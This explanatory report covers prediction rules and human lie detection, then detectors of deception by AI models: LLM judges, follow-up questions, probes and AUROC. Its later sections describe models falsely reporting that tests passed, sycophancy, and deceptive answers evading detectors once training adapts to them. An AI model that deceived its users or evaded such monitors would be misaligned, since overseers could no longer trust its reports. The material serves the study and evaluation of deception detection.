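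The evaluators also accept limits on what they may publish. Apollo Research may use what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so. OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. It takes no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It may not publish results about such models, but they will go, unredacted, to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

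## When statistical rules beat expert judgment

AISI's investigators had to decide for themselves how far to trust their measurements of the models' internal activity. They could instead have chosen a formula in advance to turn the measurements into a verdict. Psychologists had been comparing these two approaches for at least a decade when the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the results in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Meehl asked whether a clinician's judgment or a statistical rule predicts better from the same facts about a person. A statistical rule is a fixed formula or table that turns the same facts into the same prediction every time.

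*Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) reports that Meehl argued convincingly that the contest between clinicians and statistical rules was a real problem, against critics who thought it was contrived. He found about 20 studies, and in every one the rule did at least as well as the clinicians. One of them, described in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, compared college counsellors' forecasts of students' grades with a formula's. The correlation with actual grades was 0.69 for the counsellors and 0.70 for the formula. Even when the two are about equally accurate, the formula is more practical because anyone can apply it in a few minutes.

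### What the comparisons found

In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published the largest meta-analysis comparing statistical rules with clinicians' judgment, covering 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, the clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%, and the rest were close to ties. In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues looked only at predictions by mental health practitioners. They found 67 studies spanning 56 years, and the rules were 13% more accurate in the most rigorous comparisons.

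*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and later outcomes.

| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
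| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

A formula fitted to one group of people predicts that group better than it would predict new people, because it also fits coincidences in the group's data. With the strictest correction for this, the formulas' lead over the experts disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts didn't pull ahead on any.

Kuncel and colleagues say the formula predicted job performance more than 50% better than the experts did. The difference looks smaller when an employer chooses between two people. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the formula would pick the better of two random applicants about 65% of the time, compared with about 59% for the experts. That improvement is useful to a company that hires thousands of people, but the formula would still often be wrong.

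Recent reviews of medicine are much kinder to clinicians. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors' prognoses with those of statistical models. The models had a median score of 0.73, and the doctors 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every patient who goes on to have the outcome gets a higher risk than every patient who doesn't. Of 124 direct comparisons, 31 favoured the models, 35 favoured the doctors and 58 showed no significant difference. The models did have better calibration in the four studies that compared it. (The reviewers judged that 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias.)

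Results for diagnosis are similar. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that the rules are rarely better than doctors' judgment. No rule both missed fewer diagnoses and classified more patients as disease-free than doctors did in the same comparison. Doctors and rules mostly seem to differ in their threshold for diagnosing disease, where a lower threshold means fewer missed cases but more false alarms.

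These reviews probably differ from the older ones partly because doctors in ordinary practice can see and question the patient, while a model has only the facts somebody entered. Meehl compared how well experts and formulas combine the same facts. The medical results therefore don't show that doctors combine facts better than a formula, but they show that a hospital can't assume a published formula will beat its staff.

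### Why a formula gets more out of the same facts

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argues that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. He cites a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors rated specific features of each biopsy and then the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. But a formula based on their ratings of the specific features did predict survival, which shows that the doctors had noticed useful information that their overall ratings didn't reflect.

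Such losses occur partly because people are inconsistent. Kuncel and colleagues note that judges often weight the same cue differently from one candidate to the next. A manager may treat a poor test score as decisive for one applicant but excuse it for another who tells a good story about climbing a mountain. If the story has nothing to do with the job, it can only make the manager's predictions worse, while the formula is unaffected because it has no input for the story.

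Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, found a way to measure how much inconsistency reduces experts' accuracy. He used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists, who had each judged how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the formula that best predicted their ratings from those scores. This formula, called a model of the judge, can only imitate the psychologist, because it contains no information about which patients were really psychotic.

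| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the actual diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Three of the scores added together, minus two others | 0.44 |
| Best-fitting formula for the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The models beat 26 of the 29 psychologists they imitated. They usually also did better when Goldberg built them from a small set of patients and tested them on new ones. A model can beat its own source because it applies the psychologist's usual weights on days when the psychologist is tired, bored or distracted. But it also loses any real insight that a simple weighted sum can't express. In the terms of the lens model, the difference is

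advantage of the model = *G* × *R*<sub>e</sub> × (1 − *R*<sub>s</sub>) − *C* × √(1 − *R*<sub>e</sub>²) × √(1 − *R*<sub>s</sub>²)

where *R*<sub>e</sub> is the predictability of the outcome, *R*<sub>s</sub> the judge's consistency, *G* the quality of the judge's weights, and *C* the valid insight outside the weighted sum. For the typical psychologist, inconsistency cost about 0.07 and the extra insight was worth a little under 0.05, which left the model ahead by about 0.03.

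Most of the improvement in the table comes from better weights. Making a typical psychologist consistent raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.31, and replacing the psychologist's weights with the best ones raised it to 0.46. An organisation should therefore fit a formula to the outcomes of past cases if it knows them, and use a model of the judge only if it doesn't.

Later research suggests that replacing experts' judgments with a statistical model of those judgments improves accuracy less than doing the same for novices. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined results from 52 judgment tasks. Using models of the judges improved the correlation with the truth by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10). The overall gain may be larger, since correcting for measurement error in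 a subset of the tasks raised the estimate to 0.23.

Based on Hartwig and Bond's estimates for lies told by people, a model of a typical judge would have a correlation of 0.26 to 0.33 with the truth, compared with 0.21 for the judge. In the one lie-detection task in Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection, however, six polygraph interpreters who read 30 charts did slightly better than the models of themselves, by 0.06. Six people are too few to settle the matter, and they may have noticed patterns in the charts that nobody had coded as cues.

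### Equal weights

Fitting weights to outcomes takes a lot of cases. Dawes puts the requirement at 15 or 20 cases per cue, below which the fitted weights reflect too much chance. He recommends a cruder rule for smaller samples, in which an expert chooses the cues and decides whether each one points up or down, and the formula counts them all equally:

score = *z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>k</sub>, where *z* = (value − average) / standard deviation

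Dividing by the standard deviation puts the cues on the same scale, so a test marked out of 800 doesn't outweigh a grade marked out of 4. Cues that predict a worse outcome get a minus sign.

Dawes tested equal weighting on 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon, whose professors had rated their work. An equal-weight sum of test score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48 with the professors' ratings. A formula with fitted weights reached 0.38 on students Dawes hadn't used to fit it, and the admissions committee's ratings reached 0.19. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, so its true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.24 to 0.56. The comparison with the fitted weights is more informative, because it shows that fitting can make a rule worse when data are scarce.

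Even cruder rules can work. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted how prisoners would do on parole by counting their favourable factors without weighting them. Dawes's own favourite rule, for marital happiness, subtracts how often a couple fight from how often they make love. Among 42 couples, all 12 unhappy ones fought more often than they made love, but only two of the 30 happy ones did.

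Two applicants whom Dawes describes can illustrate how a judge goes wrong where such a rule doesn't. Applicant A has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and applicant B has 680 and 3.7. Suppose that A's college rates 3 for selectivity and B's rates 4. Among all applicants, the averages are 650 for the test, 3.5 for grades and 3 for selectivity, with standard deviations of 50, 0.2 and 1, and the three cues predict success about equally well. A judge impressed by A's 750 gives the test three times the weight of each other cue.

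| | Test | Grades | College | Equal-weight sum | Judge's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | +2.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +5.0 |
| Applicant B | +0.6 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +2.6 | +3.8 |

The judge prefers A, but B is the better bet. The equal-weight rule ranks B first, which is correct unless the test deserves more than about 2.1 times the weight of each other cue. This tolerance for error in the weights explains why a rule with roughly right weights often does nearly as well as one with perfect weights, while a judge who gives too much weight to one striking number can get the order wrong. B may still do worse than A, since the three cues together predict success only moderately well.

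### The broken leg and other objections

Clinicians have long objected that these contests take away information they normally rely on. That is a fair complaint about some studies, including Goldberg's, in which the psychologists never met a patient, but it doesn't explain the results on hiring and admissions. Kuncel and colleagues required that the formula use nothing the experts couldn't see. The experts still predicted less well, even though in many cases they had more information than the formula and also knew the job and the organisation.

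Meehl himself raised a better objection. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the formula. No formula will include every such rare event, so an expert who knows of one should overrule it.

Experts may see too many cases as exceptions to a statistical rule. When the rule makes a yes-or-no prediction, overruling it helps only if the rule is wrong in that case. Suppose a rule is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and an expert overrules it in 100. If the rule is right just as often in those 100 cases as in the rest, the expert corrects 20 mistakes and makes 80 new ones, and the number of right predictions falls to 740.

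An expert can improve on the rule only by changing its answer in cases where it is wrong more than half of the time. The odds that this rule is wrong are normally 1 to 4, so the expert's doubt must raise them by a factor of more than 4. A broken leg easily does that. The Dutch neuropsychologists' suspicions raised the odds of a faked or careless test result by a factor of only about 2.6. If an expert's doubts about the rule were equally informative, about 39 of every 100 changes would be corrections and 61 would be new mistakes. The more accurate the rule is, the more informative the doubt has to be. If the rule is right 90% of the time, the doubt must raise the odds by a factor of more than 9.

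Evidence that clinicians have such knowledge in ordinary cases is thin. Kuncel and colleagues report that valid insight outside the formula (*C* in the lens model) is usually zero or very small. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* tested this with therapists who predicted which of about 130 patients would stop injuring themselves. The therapists were right 63% of the time and a machine-learning model 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the therapists' predictions to the model did not improve its accuracy, which was then 65%. The therapists knew their patients, so their predictions should have helped if they often noticed decisive facts that the model lacked. With so few patients, though, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

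People who are sure of their own judgment also have little reason to consult a rule. In Sieck and Arkes (2005), *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, participants judged from five cues whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could choose to see the predictions of an equation that was right 77% of the time. Sieck and Arkes proposed that overconfidence makes people reluctant to use such help. If so, the most confident experts will be the most likely to overrule a formula, though in clinical work they are only slightly more accurate than their colleagues.

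An organisation can limit the damage by listing in advance the facts that justify an exception. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost everyone would agree on what it implies, but neither is true of a feeling that an applicant is special.

### What a rule needs, and what deception by AI models denies it

A fitted rule needs cases with known outcomes, but nobody has a set of answers from ordinary AI conversations labelled deceptive or honest. Researchers can instruct or train models to deceive and fit a rule to the results, but the rule may then detect role-play or the effects of a particular training method rather than deception. Real cases would also be scarce. At a 1% base rate, the reviewer described earlier would meet only 26 deceptive answers in six months. When one kind of answer is this rare, Dawes's 15 or 20 cases per cue should come from that kind, so 26 answers are enough to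 fit a weight for only one cue.

Goldberg designed the model of the judge for situations without known outcomes. His example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, who only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. The method could in principle work for physicians who judge whether an AI system is being deceptive, but it can only apply their existing skill more consistently. If their verdicts are unrelated to deception, the statistical model's verdicts will be too. An equal-weight rule doesn't need known outcomes either, but someone has to know whether each cue makes the predicted outcome more or less likely. That is reasonably clear when test scores are used to predict performance in graduate study, but not when a long answer or an assured tone is used to predict whether an AI system is being deceptive.

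A statistical rule is also reliable only when new cases resemble the ones it was built from. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes world politics as hard for algorithms to predict because the data are hard to quantify and it is unclear which past events are comparable to a new one. A newly released AI model presents the same problem, because its answers may resemble its predecessor's in style but differ in how often they are deceptive.

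Kuncel and colleagues are not very worried that changes in hiring will make a statistical rule outdated, because a weighted sum keeps most of its accuracy when the ideal weights drift. It fails badly only if a cue that used to predict success starts to predict failure, and they know of no case in which this has happened. It could easily happen with AI models. When people tell a story, more detail is a weak sign of honesty. But if raters reward detailed answers, training may teach a model to add the most detail where it has the least knowledge. A rule that counted detail as a sign of honesty would then make judgments less accurate.

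Measuring the cues the same way every time is the easiest condition to meet. Software can count the sources in an answer or check whether the same question gets the same reply in a new conversation. A person still has to rate cues such as plausibility, and two physicians may rate the same answer differently. Averaging their ratings would help, as averaging the 29 psychologists' judgments did.

The hardest condition to meet is that whatever is being judged doesn't adapt to the rule. Biopsies of patients with Hodgkin's disease didn't change when a researcher found a formula for them. People who fake symptoms do adapt, and those who were forewarned mostly passed the forced-choice test. Training can adapt an AI model much more thoroughly than a coach can prepare a patient.

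The dermatology study illustrates this with a simple rule, which is to distrust an answer if none of its citations seems to support it. This rule would have caught 54% of CORA's wrong answers and flagged 15% of its right ones. But the rule deals with error, where outcomes are known, and CORA's developers had not trained it to get past the rule. Suppose developers reward a model whenever its citations look supportive. If its wrong answers come to lack such a citation only as often as its right ones do, the rule will flag 15% of both. A warning will then not help distinguish wrong answers from right ones, although the model may be wrong just as often as before.

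Keeping the rule out of training delays this but may not prevent it. If developers train several versions of a model and release the one the rule flags least, that version may be the most honest, or its deceptive answers may happen to get past the rule.

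## Structured aids to lie detection, and what happens when people can overrule them

Fixed rules are better suited to detecting human lies than deception by AI models. Researchers can ask volunteers to lie, so they know which statements are false, and most people find some parts of lying hard, such as inventing details that nobody can disprove. Several lie-detection aids make use of these difficulties. They are usually more accurate than unaided people, who are right 54% of the time, but the improvement is often smaller than the first studies suggested, and the aids help only if people follow them.

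### Scoring what someone said

The most widely used aid is criteria-based content analysis, which courts in many countries admit as evidence. An assessor checks a statement, often a child's allegation of sexual abuse, for features that tend to come from real memories, such as specific details, unexpected complications and admissions of forgetting. The more of these features the assessor finds, the more credible they judge the statement.

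*The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) uses an optimistic estimate from an earlier meta-analysis to show that assessors who wanted to catch 95% of lies would also have to call 75% of true statements lies. If they misjudged only 1% of true statements, they would catch fewer than 9% of lies. If the scores of lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width, these figures imply that no threshold could classify more than about 69% of statements correctly when half are lies.

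Real assessors probably do worse than the published figures suggest. Many studies report how well the best possible threshold would separate the scores of true and false statements, not how often a person reached the right verdict. Brennen and Magnussen cite an estimate that this inflates accuracy by about 12 percentage points, so a typical 70% would fall to 58% once corrected. Judges in experiments also read many statements and learn what a detailed one looks like in that set, whereas a police officer usually has one statement and nothing to compare it with.

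Other reviews are more favourable. *Validity of content-based techniques for credibility assessment* (Oberlader, Quinten and colleagues, 2021) corrected for biased reporting in 71 studies and still found moderate to large differences between true and invented statements, although the results varied too much for a precise estimate. Scientific Content Analysis, a rival scoring method, failed to separate truths from lies.

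Sporer and Masip (2024), in *A systematic review of the validity of Criteria-based Content Analysis*, found 14 usable field studies, in which most of the criteria distinguished true accounts from false ones. Sporer, Hauch and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Field Studies on Criteria-Based Content Analysis*, report that individual criteria worked much better than most cues to deception, but that the size of the effect depended on how many of the statements were true. They accepted only studies with strict evidence of what had really happened, which matters because a conviction can't confirm a statement if the court convicted because the statement was convincing.

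### Questions that make lying harder

Strategic use of evidence means holding back evidence until a speaker has committed to an account, as in the example of the employee and the shop receipt. The 85% accuracy reported for it comes from a 2006 experiment in Sweden, in which police recruits questioned mock suspects. Recruits trained in the method correctly judged 85.7% of the liars and 85% of the honest suspects, while untrained recruits correctly judged 55% and 57.1%, respectively. An accusation by a trained recruit therefore multiplied the odds that the suspect was lying by about 5.7, compared with 1.3 for an untrained one.

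Brennen and Magnussen consider this approach the best general advice for practitioners. But the interviewer needs evidence, preferably evidence the suspect doesn't expect.

An interviewer without evidence can ask for details that somebody could check. A suspect who says she was on the number 25 bus gives the police a driver to question and perhaps camera footage to review, while one who says she was alone in her kitchen gives them little to investigate. Liars want to sound specific without getting caught. A meta-analysis of 28 comparisons found that honest people offered moderately more checkable details than liars, and about as many uncheckable ones. Brennen and Magnussen warn that most of the studies were small, that the method's inventors worked on many of those with the largest effects, and that nobody had yet shown that the method works in the field.

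Other methods increase the mental effort of lying, for instance by asking unexpected questions. *A cognitive approach to lie detection*, a meta-analysis, put their accuracy at 71%, against 56% for standard interviews. Critics who reanalysed the same data found a much smaller advantage. A later meta-analysis put accuracy at 60%, or 55% after correcting for unpublished results.

In the wallet-theft experiment by Masip and colleagues, interviewers asked suspects about trivial details of their alibis, such as the colour of an office door, and repeated the interview a week later without warning. A formula based on answer consistency correctly classified about 70% of the suspects, and one based on evasive answers correctly classified 85%. Such formulas usually do worse on new people, but the interviewers, who could hear the evasive answers, were right only 54% of the time.

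### One good cue

If people collect useful cues but combine them badly, they might do better with fewer. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested this in nine studies. In the first four, some judges rated only how detailed a statement was or how easy it was to check, while others judged its honesty using any cues they liked. The last two studies compared judges who considered only detail with judges who considered detail and three other cues.

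In two of the studies, 338 people read students' accounts of what they had been doing on campus. Half the accounts were lies by students who had just staged the theft of an exam. On a scale from −100 to 100, judges who rated honesty gave the true accounts an average of 27 and the false ones 25. Judges who rated detail gave them 37 and 15. The result was similar for 192 people who read interview transcripts in German, and it didn't depend on whether judges knew the purpose was to detect lies. But the choice of cue mattered. When 171 people watched videos, ratings of detail separated truths from lies well, while ratings of how often the speaker looked away hardly did.

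The table shows how often these ratings led to correct verdicts, both in the original study and in Zickfeld and Elbæk's (2025) replication, *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*.

| Test | Detail only | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Campus accounts, 338 judges | 65–67% | 50–52% (any cues) |
| Live interviews, 4 interviewers and 44 speakers | 79% | none |
| Study 8, 146 judges | 59% | 54% (four cues) |
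| Study 9, 405 judges | 66% | 59% (four cues) |
| Replication with a decision rule | 67% | 64% (four cues) |
| Replication without a decision rule | 62% | 64% (four cues) |

The figures for the campus accounts overstate how accurate an individual judge would be, because Verschuere and colleagues averaged many people's ratings of each account before classifying it. The 79% accuracy comes from interviewers who believed anyone they scored at six or more out of ten for detail. They were right about 91% of the honest speakers and 67% of the liars. With only 44 speakers, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 65% to 90%.

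Zickfeld and Elbæk tested 549 people. They count Study 9 as replicated, but the advantage of using a single cue shrank from seven percentage points to three, and their statistical test barely favoured a real difference over no difference. Study 8 did not replicate. People who considered only how detailed a statement was did slightly worse than those who considered four cues, unless they had an explicit rule for turning their rating into a verdict. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the rule rather than from ignoring the other cues. This would also explain an older result that Verschuere and colleagues describe, in which people correctly rated true statements as more detailed but then gave verdicts no better than chance.

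Telling people to look for detail can also make them worse at spotting lies. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, Arabic speakers watched an interview with either an honest or a deceptive person. Of those who saw the deceptive person, 43% recognised the deception without special instructions, but only 23% did after being told to look for detail. The study seems to have used a single liar, who may have been unusually good at supplying detail, but a judge who relies on that cue alone has no protection against such a person.

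Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge that their liars were following instructions and that people with more at stake might add details to seem credible. They also tested the cue only on accounts of past events that honest speakers were able and willing to describe.

### An algorithm for Golden Balls

In the final round of the British television show *Golden Balls*, two contestants talk briefly and then each secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a prize that averaged more than £13,000. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Contestants almost always say they will split, but 46% steal.

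In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025), 615 people watched 20 of these conversations each and predicted what one of the contestants would do. They were right 53.5% of the time, and would have been right about 54% of the time if they had always answered "split". Learning the contestant's real choice after each prediction didn't help, and people's estimates of their own accuracy were unrelated to how well they did.

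An algorithm trained on 302 contestants correctly classified 65.6% of another 128 and did better than roughly nine in ten participants. It used measurements of facial expressions, voice and words, but also the size of the prize and the contestant's age, since older contestants stole less. Its predictions were therefore based partly on which people tend to steal, not only on signs of lying.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy then gave the algorithm's advice to new participants. Everyone watched the same 20 videos, and some people saw flags on four of them. Two flags marked the contestant as very likely to steal, and two as very unlikely to. Three of the four flags were correct, but participants didn't know how accurate the flags were. One group saw each flag before the video, and another saw it afterwards.

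| | No flags | Flag before the video | Flag after the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very unlikely" videos | 37% | 27% | 36% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very likely" videos | 44% | 65% | 53% |
| Correct predictions, both kinds of video | 52% | 64% | 55% |

Flags were much more influential when people saw them first. People who relied on the flags completely would have been right 75% of the time. Those who saw them first achieved about half of that possible improvement, and those who saw them last achieved about an eighth. (The first group was also about three points more accurate on videos without flags, probably by luck, so the real difference is somewhat smaller.)

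Both groups had the same information by the time they answered. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that people who see a flag before forming an opinion look for evidence that supports the flag, while people who already have an opinion use it to judge the flag. The participants' own explanations fit this. When the flag came first, 71% said they had followed it or combined it with their own view, compared with 35% when it came last.

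Showing advice early makes people rely on it more, but doesn't make them better at recognising when it is wrong. The radiologists who saw a supposed AI rating with each mammogram followed many bad suggestions. Early advice therefore helps only if the aid is clearly more accurate than the person using it.

### Rejected accusations

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people follow an AI lie detector when they know how accurate it is. Each of the 373 participants read ten statements, half of them deceptive, about events such as an operation or a car accident. Each statement came with a verdict from a fictitious AI system on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants gave their own verdict on the same scale. Half the participants were told that the system was 54% accurate and the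 other half 89%, and the verdicts they saw were right about that often.

Participants moved the rating towards truth by an average of 19 points when the system called a statement a lie, but towards deception by only five when it called a statement true. They changed the more accurate system's ratings less. They also changed the ratings more for confident accusations than for hesitant ones, though Loconte and colleagues had expected the opposite for the accurate system.

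The larger departures from confident verdicts may show only that people prefer moderate ratings. A participant who ignored the system and rated every statement zero would depart by five points from a rating of −5 and by 45 points from a rating of −45. A preference for moderate ratings can't explain why participants resisted accusations so much more than verdicts of truth, or why their changes made the ratings less accurate. The better system had a 90% chance of rating a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen lie, but this fell to 76% after participants adjusted the ratings.

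Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. First, people overestimate their own ability to detect lies. Those who thought they were better at it than the system departed from its judgments more, although the correlation was modest (0.34). Second, people ordinarily assume that others are honest, and may want more evidence than the system's judgment before accusing someone, because a false accusation has harmful social consequences.

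People sometimes follow such advice. In a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, only a third of participants paid for a lie-detection algorithm's prediction when given the choice, but those who did followed it closely, even when it predicted that someone was lying. People who seek advice have presumably already begun to doubt their own judgment.

### What the override costs

People who could overrule the aid did worse than the aid alone in each of these studies except the one with a nearly useless system. Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere had already found this in 2021 with an algorithm that judged written statements.

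| Task | Aid alone | People who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Written statements, Kleinberg and Verschuere | 69% right | No better than chance |
| *Golden Balls*, flag before the video | 75% right | 64% right |
| *Golden Balls*, flag after the video | 75% right | 55% right |
| AI lie detector with 89% accuracy | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| AI lie detector with 54% accuracy | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The last two rows give the probability that a true statement gets a higher rating than a lie. The small gain in the final row could be due to chance. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's study, accuracy fell to the level of guessing even when people could adjust the algorithm's verdict only within limits.

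As with any statistical rule, overruling a flag that is right 75% of the time improves accuracy only when other evidence more than triples the odds that the flag is wrong. An untrained person's impression of a stranger is far weaker evidence than that. Physicians who used CORA also scored below CORA, but well above what they had scored alone, because they knew a lot about dermatology. Loconte and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis that found the same pattern, in which combining people with AI tends to help on tasks where people are better than the AI and to hurt where the AI is better.

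There is still a good case for letting people overrule a lie detector. Loconte and colleagues note that many researchers consider 70% accuracy too low for sensitive decisions. If one person in ten is lying, a detector that correctly classifies 70% of lies and 70% of truths will be wrong in about four of every five accusations.

Accuracy also counts a false accusation and a missed lie as equally bad. If *p* is the probability that someone is lying, an accusation is justified only when

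*p* / (1 − *p*) > harm of a false accusation / harm of a missed lie

If a false accusation is nine times as harmful as a missed lie, the judge should be more than 90% sure before accusing someone. A person who overrules the aid most of the times it flags someone as lying may be acting sensibly, even though this lowers the share of correct verdicts. The grounds for an accusation matter too. The *Golden Balls* algorithm would rate a young contestant as more likely to lie than an older one who said the same things, and a person can refuse to treat youth as evidence of lying.

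But caution about accusations justifies doubting the system only when it classifies someone as lying, and Loconte's participants also doubted it when it classified someone as honest. An organisation that fears false accusations can raise the aid's threshold for everyone, which is fairer than relying on each reviewer's impression of each speaker. Overriding the aid is most useful when a reviewer has evidence that the aid did not use, such as a confirmed alibi.

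### Which aids could work on a model's text

Several of these aids depend on the limits of human memory. Criteria-based content analysis assumes that honest speakers describe something they remember and that liars invent their accounts. A language model answering a medical question has no such memory, whether or not its answer is true, and it can add complications or admit uncertainty either way. Rating how detailed an answer is has the same weakness. There is also little reason to think that unexpected questions strain a model the way they strain a person with a rehearsed alibi.

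Checkable details remain useful, but only if a reviewer looks them up instead of counting them.

Repeating a question also works differently on a model than on a person. Earlier studies found human liars at least as consistent as truth tellers, because liars often rehearse their story while honest people forget things. A model in a new conversation normally can't see its earlier answer, so it can't repeat it on purpose. But it may still give the same false answer twice, and an honest model that is unsure may give two different answers.

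Strategic use of evidence transfers best to AI systems, because it relies on what the questioner knows. Suppose a programmer has a log showing that two tests failed. If the programmer pastes in the log, the model will probably acknowledge the failures, but if the programmer first asks how the tests went, a false report will contradict the log. Withholding information also helps with sycophancy, since a model can't echo a diagnosis that the physician hasn't mentioned.

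However, a contradiction is weaker evidence of deception in a model than in a suspect. A suspect who falsely denies visiting a shop on Tuesday probably remembers going there, but a model that wrongly reports passing tests may have misread the output.

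## Automated detectors of deception by AI models

A programmer with a test log can expose a false report, but a company whose models write thousands of reports a day needs software to do most of the checking. That software can use evidence that human liars don't provide, because whoever runs a model can often read its reasoning, question it about the same answer many times, and record its internal activity while it writes. Researchers have built four main kinds of detector that use this evidence.

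### What the detectors measure

The simplest detector is another AI model that reads the suspect model's output. Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro whole conversations, including the chain of thought but not the standing instructions, which might have revealed an order to lie. GPT-5.5 Pro rated its confidence that the suspect model had lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a detection. A detector that sees only the answers has much the same information as a human reader, and the chain of thought adds useful evidence only if the suspect model writes down its real reasons.

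An automated detector's results also depend on how much text it is given. In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had AI agents work through 14 linked tasks for a start-up and used GPT-5 to audit what the agents wrote. GPT-5 flagged 64% of GPT-4o's turns as deceptive when it had the whole history, compared with 51% when it judged single turns. Some deception is detectable only when a later turn contradicts an earlier one, but some of the extra flags could be false alarms, so the higher rate doesn't prove that detection improved.

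Another approach is to ask the model further questions and see whether its answers shift after a lie. Pacchiardi and colleagues published a method in 2023 that follows a suspect answer with 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. For each question, the detector records how much more probable the model makes "yes" than "no". A formula fitted to earlier lies and honest answers then turns the 50 numbers into a probability that the model lied. The method doesn't require knowing why lying shifts the answers, as long as the shift is consistent.

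A more direct version asks "Did you respond truthfully?" and calculates

score = log P("No") − log P("Yes")

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses this as one of its detectors. Suppose a model always replies "Yes", but gives "No" a 20% probability after a lie and 1% after an honest answer. The score is about −1.4 after the lie and −4.6 after the honest answer, a difference that someone reading only the replies would not see.

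Another way to test for deception is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be true. Asad and colleagues had the model choose from ten categories, from "almost certainly incorrect" to "almost certainly correct", and converted its choice to a number from 0.05 to 0.95. The deception score is one minus that number. This method requires only ordinary access to the model.

A probe needs much more access. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and returns a probability of deception. The standard version uses the list *h* from a single layer:

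*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w* · *h* + *b*)</sup>)

Here *w* · *h* is a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers find the weights *w* and the constant *b* by fitting the formula to examples labelled as lies or honest answers. A probe is therefore a statistical rule that uses activations as cues, and like other fitted rules, it needs cases with known outcomes.

### AUROC

Each of these detectors produces a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be to raise an alarm. Most studies avoid this choice by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

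Suppose a detector gives three deceptive answers scores of 9, 6 and 4, and three honest answers scores of 7, 3 and 1. There are nine ways to pair a deceptive answer with an honest one. The deceptive answer scores higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78.

The curve in the name shows how the hit rate rises as a detector's user tolerates more false alarms. For a detector described in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), the hit rate rose from 35% to 99.8% as the permitted false alarm rate went from 0 to 25%.

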